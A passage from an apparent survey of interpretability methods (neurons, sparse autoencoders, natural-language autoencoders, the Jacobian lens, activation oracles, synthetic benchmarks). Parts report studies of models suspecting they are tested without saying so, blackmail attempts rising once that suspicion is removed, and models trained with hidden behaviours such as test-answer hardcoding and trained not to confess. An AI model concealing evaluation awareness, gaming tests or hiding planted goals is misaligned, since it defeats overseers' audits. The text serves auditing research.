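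Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure concerns single occasions, so it does not rule out a neuron that contributes different things at different times. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model forget a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

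### Neurons and the objections to SAEs

Within a given network, neurons avoid the problem of seeds because they are part of the network, so every researcher starts with the same list. They are also more plausible units of the computation than most directions, because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately.

They still have the problem of by-products. In the |x| network, the two neurons are the features "positive" and "negative", but the network uses only their sum. Describing when each neuron fires would miss this. Examining their outputs would help, because both neurons add the same thing. This is a good reason to prefer Shone and Dunlap's approach over descriptions based only on when neurons fire.

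Describing neurons raises the same difficulty as describing SAE features. In networks with random weights, SAE features can have good descriptions because they respond to single words, and the same might be true of neurons. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the neurons that carried the hard property mostly responded to the easy one, so an accurate description of such a neuron's strongest activations could leave out the hard property.

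Sparsity also looks less impressive in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has an expert that processes every token, and they left that expert untouched. Counting it raises the share they kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

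The same study found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. Some of the selectivity may therefore come from the router sending each expert only certain tokens. inneratom-ai had not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and expected that the result might differ there.

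A 2.9% rise in loss could also hide damage to rare abilities, which have little effect on average loss but may be the ones a safety assessor cares about. Bushnaq argues that GPT-4 could lose 95% of its circuits and still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) similarly asks for tests on inputs unlike ordinary text, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Without such tests, we can't tell whether a neuron's description holds beyond the data it was tested on, and probes have the same problem.

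Neurons also cover only part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. If she is right, neurons could be a good way to read what each MLP adds to the residual stream, but reading the stream itself would still require another method.

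Decomposing activations without labels has produced respectable practical results so far. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise SAEs, has moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, such as monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

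## Translating activations into words

SAE features and neurons are identified only by number, so someone has to name them. Anthropic published two methods in 2026 that produce words directly. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA), published in May, generates a few short paragraphs about an activation. The Jacobian lens, published in July, ranks the words in the model's vocabulary. Each method applies one rule to any activation a layer produces and needs no labels for the properties it reports.

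### Two language models with a text between them

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) built from two copies of the language model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, is prompted to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a token would normally go. It then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It uses the description, its only information about the original activation h, to produce an estimate, ĥ.

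Training scales all activations to length 1 and minimises the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained, which is R² for whole activations:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't, because its output is a sequence of sampled words and the error has no gradient with respect to a choice between "king" and "queen". The researchers therefore train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, using −‖h − ĥ‖² as the reward. For the open models they studied, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first and less likely to write the third.

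This only works well from a good starting point. Before the reinforcement learning, both copies train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. Training on the summaries alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while their scores went up. A penalty for moving too far from the starting point also helps keep the text readable. So the readability comes mostly from the summaries and the penalty, and the summaries may also have passed on some of Claude's assumptions about what goes on inside a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

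### What the descriptions get right

The researchers tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would do well on all five tests, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

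Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, ran their own tests on four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave a separate language model only the NLA's description and asked it questions about the text or the open model's behaviour. It classified the text correctly 79% to 86% of the time and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

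They also trained NLAs and checked whether the descriptions contained more than the general topic. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different for each. Early in training, the correct answer to such a question was typically two to three times as probable given the matching description as given the description of a closely related text. Within a few hundred updates, it was three to eleven times as probable.

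### Replies in Russian

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka.

In one check, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They then searched the descriptions for five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. The descriptions for each conversation repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the training data might include prompts translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language. The researchers later found data of this kind.

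The training data is strong evidence about the cause, since it exists independently of the NLA. It is weaker evidence that anyone needed the NLA to find it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave Claude Opus a description of the behaviour without the cause, and it could guess the cause. The same was true of three other published case studies. (Guessing is easier to credit in hindsight, of course, and the people running the audit had to decide which of many possible guesses to follow up.)

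### What good reconstruction guarantees

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the training objective does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) objects that reconstruction quality is still used to test whether a description is faithful.

A high score guarantees that the text, together with what the reconstructor has learned, is enough to recover most of the activation. The text can still be false in at least three ways.

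The two copies could develop a private code. If the verbalizer wrote "walnut" whenever the original text was in French, the reconstructor would learn the connection and the score would rise. To test for such codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only a little, and the gap between the original and altered descriptions did not widen with training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but no evidence against false statements that work as signals, because a good paraphrase keeps them.

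False statements of this kind seem to occur. One text that Lek and colleagues used explained that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis and invented other details. The false name could still help the reconstructor by indicating that the text reveals someone's real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did the most damage, followed by false claims related to the text and then unrelated false claims. The pattern was noisy, so the reconstructor is a poor way to tell whether an individual claim is false.

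Finally, a detail that the reconstructor ignores costs nothing, so training has little reason to remove it.

Lek and colleagues split the descriptions into separate claims and compared each with the original text. In the four released NLAs, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. These figures probably overstate how many claims are wrong, because a correct report of what the model expects to come next may have no support in the text so far. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* similarly avoids calling an implausible description false, because nobody can rule out that a model processing a baking recipe is computing something about dogs, although this is unlikely.

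Researchers disagree about whether training makes the false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in Claude models, while Lek and colleagues found that the rate rose along with the reconstruction score in three open models. According to their summary of *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, NLAs with different starting points can reach similar reconstruction scores while differing in how plausible their descriptions are. So the score doesn't single out one description, much as the labels in earlier sections didn't single out one probe. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that results on every evaluation improved early in training, but that results on some of their auditing evaluations could get worse with further training. They reduced the number of false claims with extensions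 to the method, which also draw on several layers and token positions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for their themes and trust a specific claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Both habits have some support, since thematic and recurring claims were more often true when checked against the text. It is unknown whether these habits also work for claims about the model's thoughts.

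### True statements that earn no reward

Reconstruction can also fail to reward the truth. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor has to guess one vector of length 1. With no description, guessing (1, 0) gives squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. A true description that rules out the two vertical vectors leaves errors of 0 and 4, which also average 2. In general, the lowest achievable error is

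2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Information that leaves this average unchanged earns nothing.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies halfway between two candidates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), a description of the original as horizontal identifies it as (1, 0). In three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, while unsupported claims increased less. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it still rewards descriptions for helping to predict the activation rather than for being true.

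*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that improving the reconstruction of activations did not necessarily improve the reconstruction of the model's subsequent behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem with variance, in a network where half of the task depended on about 5% of the variance in a layer.

Editing a description gives more direct evidence that the model uses the information in it. Given the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 writes a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common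 endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. A similar edit changed "reward" to "penalty" and made the model more likely to pick an odd number, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This makes it less likely that the method simply pushes the model towards whatever words the new description contains.

### How uniform an NLA is

A trained verbalizer will describe any activation from its layer, so in that respect it is a uniform procedure. Its free text is also closer than probe outputs to the log of thoughts that Chalmers proposed. But it samples its words at random, so it can describe the same activation in different ways, and researchers may need to train a new one for each model and layer. The method assumes that language can express what the activation contains and that a description useful for rebuilding the activation will usually be true. Researchers validated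 it against known answers that were mostly facts about the input text.

The most interesting use of these descriptions is on questions without known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions as aware, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced a suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the percentage of transcripts counted as aware or left it unchanged.

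These results fit the hypothesis, but both comparisons change the text as well as how the model interprets it. A verbalizer might infer from traces of the text that it looks like an exam question, even if the model draws no such conclusion. The researchers accept that the verbalizer could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activation. They also steered the model along a direction for being under evaluation, and the measure changed as they expected. But it missed some cases in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, where the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing.

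### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the second language model with a matrix. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), the matrix for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The expression in brackets, a Jacobian, records how much each number in the last layer's activation at token t′ would change if someone slightly changed each number in layer ℓ's activation at token t. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts, over every token t, and over every t′ at or after t. To read an activation h, they compute

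lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later.

Suppose a layer's activation h is (3, 1), and the model's output step scores "ant" by the first number in the last layer and "spider" by the second. An older method, the logit lens, applies that step directly to h and ranks "ant" first, by 3 to 1. The Jacobian lens first multiplies h by the matrix J_ℓ to account for what later layers usually do. If they usually double the first number and then swap the two, J_ℓ h is (1, 6), and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first, by 6 to 1.

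One real example used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens ranked "spider" highly at middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026) tried a similar prompt on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers. "Spiders" was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26.

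### Swapping the spider for an ant

To find out whether the model uses what the lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the activation. Each word has a direction, given by its row of W_U J_ℓ. They put the directions for "spider" and "ant" in the columns of a matrix V, calculate how much of each the activation contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest alone:

c = V⁺h

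h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Here V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, converts the activation into the two amounts. After the swap, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

The lens's directions come from average effects on the output, so we would expect adding "ant" to make the model write "ant". The change to "6" is more informative, because later layers must have used the swapped concept to look up the number of legs. Across 50 puzzles of this kind, the swap made the new answer the model's top choice 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

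The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as it should if the model uses the animal to find the answer.

A single direction can also affect answers to several kinds of question. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But over 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 made the right new answer the top choice, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps of numbers worked poorly, either because the model does its arithmetic elsewhere or because it represents small numbers in directions that don't match their words.

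### A small share of the activation

At a typical token, the lens finds about 25 words active at above-chance levels. Together they explain at most 10 percentage points more of the variance in the layer's activations than the same number of random directions would. *J-Space* points out that this does not mean they take up 10% of the layer's dimensions or contain 10% of its information.

Lens directions affect a model's answers much more than their share of variance suggests. Gurnee and colleagues built directions for unspoken concepts such as "China" without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split each direction into a part made of 25 lens directions, which explained about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part redirected the answer in 61% of 90 puzzles, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's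 rate fell to 6% when they also held the relevant lens directions fixed, which prevented later layers from restoring the concept in those directions.

If these results hold generally, an NLA that explains 80% of the variance could, in principle, capture none of what the lens reads.

### What the lens leaves out

By design, the lens covers only content that tends to make the model produce a particular token, so "prompt injection" has to appear as two separate entries. A concept with no word of its own may be scattered over many entries or missing. The list also has no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any sign of how they are related. The lens therefore could not distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans" any better than the concept readings that Chalmers discusses.

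The lens can also miss effects because it averages. Suppose later layers turn a number x into |x|. Raising x raises the output when x is positive and lowers it when x is negative. If both cases are equally common, the average effect is zero, so the lens would show nothing even though the output depends entirely on x.

The lens also misses much of what the model computes. When Claude continues a passage whose lines all break at the same width, it breaks new lines at about the right place, but no numbers appear in the lens. The count does appear when someone asks how long the line is. In another test, researchers followed a Spanish passage with a question or instruction and swapped "Spanish" for "French" only at the tokens of that question or instruction. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued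 the passage in Spanish when asked to.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which uses concepts the model could put into words, and automatic processing, which doesn't. They can't predict which kind a new task will use. This gap matters for safety because, as they acknowledge, a well-practised form of misbehaviour might run automatically. In the blackmail test, the lens found words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the corresponding directions and related ones, the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The lens had found something the model was using, though not necessarily everything.

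The lens is more consistent than an NLA because it uses one fixed matrix per layer, so the same activation always gives the same list. It assumes that an average, linear effect is a good guide to what an activation means in a particular context. The known answers used to test it were mostly unspoken intermediate steps in puzzles, such as the spider, or 21 and then 42 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some lists from later layers also make no sense.

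### Loud signals and decodable ones

A lens needs no labels, so it could help researchers decide where to train a probe. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tested this on two language models that reason in writing about how to cross a grid. For a set of words about direction, they define loudness as

loudness = log Σ lens(h)_v

where the sum runs over the words v in the set. They then trained probes to predict which way the model would move if it had to stop reasoning and answer at that point.

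Probes were more accurate where direction words were louder in the lens's output. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained at random positions was right 75% of the time at loud positions and 66% at random ones (chance was 25%). The relationship persisted when the researchers removed the direction words in the model's reasoning and the two tokens on either side of each, so the probes weren't just detecting those words in the text. The loudness of words about the grid's layout did not predict the direction probes' accuracy. Using the lens to choose a layer was not clearly better than picking the middle one.

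But the lens barely predicted which direction the model would choose. Its top-ranked direction was correct 27% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 33% in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so seeing "left" at the top of the list did not justify concluding that the model was about to go left. The lens gave a strong signal that the model was dealing with directions, but decoding the chosen direction took a trained probe. Dimofte and colleagues made no interventions, so their results show what can be decoded from the activations, not whether the model uses it.

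### Models that answer questions about activations

Users of an NLA can't choose what its descriptions cover. Someone with a particular question can instead use what is often called an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Its training data pairs activations with questions whose answers researchers know. For example, they might tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about that model's behaviour.

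An oracle seems very uniform because it will answer any question about any activation, but it needs labelled examples, so the extrapolation problem returns. Using it assumes that what it learned from questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle's answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They treat an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian as stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

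### Information beyond the input text

A system that reads activations might answer questions correctly by recovering the input text and working out the answers from that text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it comes from a model's internal states and nobody could get it just by prompting the model. Their basic test gives the same questions to a language model that sees only the input text. If that model does as well as the system that reads activations, correct answers to those questions don't show that the system conveys anything beyond what can be worked out from the input.

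A reader trained to answer questions from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% on questions such as which currency a country uses. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the text. For a model from Mistral, the scores were 61% with the activations and 68% with only the text. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text also averaged 64%, so the activations contained enough of the text to explain the reader's success.

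To separate what the target model had learned from what the reader model had learned, researchers trained a target on facts about invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. The target learned the facts, but readers that hadn't seen them scored 0% when answering from its activations. In another version, the names suggested a different background from the one the target had learned, and the reader's answers matched the suggested background better. The researchers also trained only the reader on the invented people. It then answered with 12% to 45% accuracy, depending on the question, from the activations of a target that had learned nothing about them. Guessing would account for some of this accuracy, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

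These tests are hard, and the readers may not be the only reason for the 0%. When Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of a target that had learned such facts, it was right only 18% to 38% of the time, so the answers may have been hard to find in those activations. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, so such mismatches in knowledge are less likely, but it is also harder to tell whether a fact in a description came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. The Jacobian lens has no separate store of facts, because its matrix comes entirely from the target.

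Karvonen and colleagues tested whether activation readers help predict what a model will do. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30. They collected many such experiments and, for each one, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether a proposed edit to the original conversation would change the model's behaviour. Claude worked either from the conversation alone or with the help of an oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

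None of the tools improved Opus's predictions for either of the two models studied, and replacing Opus with predictors from OpenAI and Google made no difference. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the feature caused the behaviour. The NLA's text stated this causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

A reading can be true even if it adds nothing to the transcript. Anyone who reads the prompt about webs will think of a spider, and the model does use "spider" to find its answer. A faithful reading matches a good guess whenever the model computes what a sensible person would expect, so the informative cases are those where the two differ. To find such cases, Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs on which the target and the reader would give different answers. Karvonen and colleagues also exclude methods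 that intervene on the model from their experiments, because a predictor that could change the model's activations could approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result.

Still, the result is a bad sign for harder questions that editing the prompt can't cleanly answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Similar tools had helped investigators find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such quirks are easier to find because they show up as ideas absent from the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, and investigators need to know which part mattered.

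## Testing reading methods on networks whose computation is known

Most of the tests so far compare a reading with facts about the inputs, such as what is on a board, rather than with how the network reaches its output. To test whether a reading method recovers a network's computation, researchers need networks whose computation they already know. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so researchers have to build such networks themselves.

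### Programs compiled into weights

The most direct way to know what a network computes is to write the program first. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. One standard program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, and attention then averages the marks up to the current position. For "x a x b" the results are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. If a reading method identifies some other component as the one that does the averaging, the method is wrong.

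*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their compiled networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) works in the opposite direction, recovering programs from small transformers that learned their tasks by ordinary training.

Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that none of their features are in superposition. A method could do well on these networks just by looking for nonzero values.

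### Networks trained to follow a program

Gupta and colleagues instead train new transformers to follow the compiled programs. They choose which component will represent each step of a program, make the same interchange intervention on the program and the transformer, and penalise the transformer if the outputs differ. This reverses distributed alignment search, because the map between steps and components stays fixed while training changes the network.

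This is not quite enough, because components without an assigned step can still do some of the work. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and component A is supposed to hold 3x. A network could output

A + 2 + B − C

where B and C both equal x. Swapping A always has the right effect, but swapping B alone also changes the output, so the program leaves out part of what the network does. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the unassigned components and penalise any change in the output.

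Gupta and colleagues' collection has 86 networks. In the 16 they used to compare methods, swaps had the intended effect on every validation example. But setting unassigned components to zero sometimes changed the output, and they accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct. Even so, ACDC, a method that uses interventions to test connections, was clearly better at finding the known circuits than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Previous comparisons, on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two.

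In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on the sentences in which John gives Mary a bag. They scored methods by AUROC, here the chance that a method ranks a connection in the known circuit above one outside it. They also ran the methods on GPT-2, where nobody knows the true circuit for certain, and measured how much the behaviour of the circuits the methods found differed from the full model's.

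| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating the effect of patching from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each connection measures exactly the effects that the gradient methods estimate, yet it did worse than random on the known circuit and best on GPT-2. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, or that the effects of single connections don't predict what happens when many change together. The method's score of 0.28 on the known circuit could also be due to chance, since there was only one such circuit. But the GPT-2 score alone would not have revealed a problem.

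A later contest on the same benchmark brought in eight new methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that several match or slightly beat the older methods on language models. None of the new methods has a score on the known circuit, where 0.81 is still the best result listed.

MIB also tests methods for locating an algorithm's variables, and SAE features did no better than neurons in these tests. The tests use ordinary language models, so the variables, such as the carry in Llama's addition, are only hypotheses, and a low score may result from a wrong hypothesis rather than a poor method.

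### Choosing between circuits

When researchers don't know the true circuit, they usually judge candidates by faithfulness. They replace the signals from everything outside the circuit and check how closely the output still matches the full network's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better circuit scores higher, using networks that included ten from InterpBench.

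The researchers made rival circuits by swapping some of a known circuit's connections for others, keeping the size the same. They counted one circuit as better than another if it gave the full network's answer more often on new prompts. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the worse of two rivals had the higher faithfulness score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. When the replacements were zeros, the rate reached 70%. In one network, with zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons with the known circuit, and these worse circuits matched the network's answer 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they outscored.

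The results with zeros may partly reflect how InterpBench networks learn, since their training uses swaps and never zeros. But the problem also appeared in ordinary language models. Among circuits that four standard search methods had found, faithfulness preferred the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even with signals from other prompts. (Geng and colleagues' yardstick is itself a test of behaviour, so a circuit can do well on it without being the one the network uses.)

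### Known features

To test SAEs, researchers can build activations directly from known features, without a network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combined 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. Three of the four kinds of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them when every direction was equally likely to be active, so the task was possible in that setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a related failure in *SynthSAEBench*, which uses more realistic synthetic data. One type of SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

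In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used real language models but controlled the text. They generated about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They repeated some sentences to set how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. They then trained probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

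Probes found each concept much better than the single SAE feature that correlated best with it did, until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and reading a concept as well as possible generally took about ten of them.

Since most features responded to one concept, the researchers expected that steering with a feature would change only that concept. They measured this by

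selectivity = |change in the target concept| / Σ |changes in other concepts|

The average for one kind of SAE on Pythia-70M was 0.29, so the side effects added up to roughly three times the intended effect. That sum covers several other concepts, so each side effect was usually smaller than the intended one. The best average was 0.84. Making the concepts more correlated in the training data had no consistent effect on selectivity.

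The side effects did not come from features interfering with one another. Suppose steering with a science feature raises the science score by 4 and the positive-sentiment score by 1, and steering with a sentiment feature raises the science score by 2 and the positive-sentiment score by 3. If the features don't interact, steering with both will raise the scores by 6 and 4. For real features, adding the separate effects in this way predicted the actual changes with an R² of at least 0.98. Two features can therefore act quite separately inside a network and still affect the same concepts in its output.

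The researchers measured these effects with probes on the last layer, after setting features to five times their normal maximum. Some of the side effects may come from pushing the network into unusual states.

### Planted behaviours

Another kind of known answer is a behaviour that researchers train into a model for investigators to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 such models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained, by one of two methods, not to confess to it.

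The investigator, an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% when it also had the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text. It did not examine the target's internals.

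Tools that read or changed activations did less well. These included SAEs, activation oracles and steering, but not natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic published later. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three points.

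Individual cases were more encouraging. On one model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, adding an SAE raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Activation oracles raised them to 14, and the best text-based tools to 15. On a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. AuditBench therefore measures the investigator and the tool together, and a better investigator might do more with the same features.

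Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what they trained it to do, but not how it does it. The model may not have learned the rule they intended. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* explains how a small transformer assigned its labels, and argues that it had not learned the labelling function its makers had asked people to find. Sheshadri and colleagues did check that their models showed the planted behaviours more often than the original Llama did.

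### Understanding as prediction

All these tests require knowing the answer in advance, but Hilton (2026) proposes a standard in *AlgZoo* that does not. AlgZoo is a collection of networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. They learned simple tasks by ordinary training, so nobody planted an algorithm in them. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and substantial work on one with 432 has not produced a full understanding.

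By ARC's standard, an explanation of why a network performs well should let us reason from its weights to calculate how well it performs. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used a similar idea to calculate guarantees for permutation networks, but ARC asks for an accurate estimate rather than a proof.

The alternative to understanding a network is sampling, which means running it on random inputs and counting its mistakes. Sampling is hard to beat, since a thousand samples are enough to estimate an accuracy of 95% to within about 0.7 percentage points. But understanding the network can help a great deal with rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that requires three independent conditions. If each holds for about one in a million inputs, all three hold for about one in 10¹⁸, which is too rare to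 measure by sampling. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

#### A network with ten parameters

One AlgZoo network has two neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x and then y, and has to give the position of the second largest, which is simply the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After the first number, its neurons hold

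h = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x))

The first value minus the second is always x, so at the next step the network can compute

h = (ReLU(y − x), ReLU(x − y))

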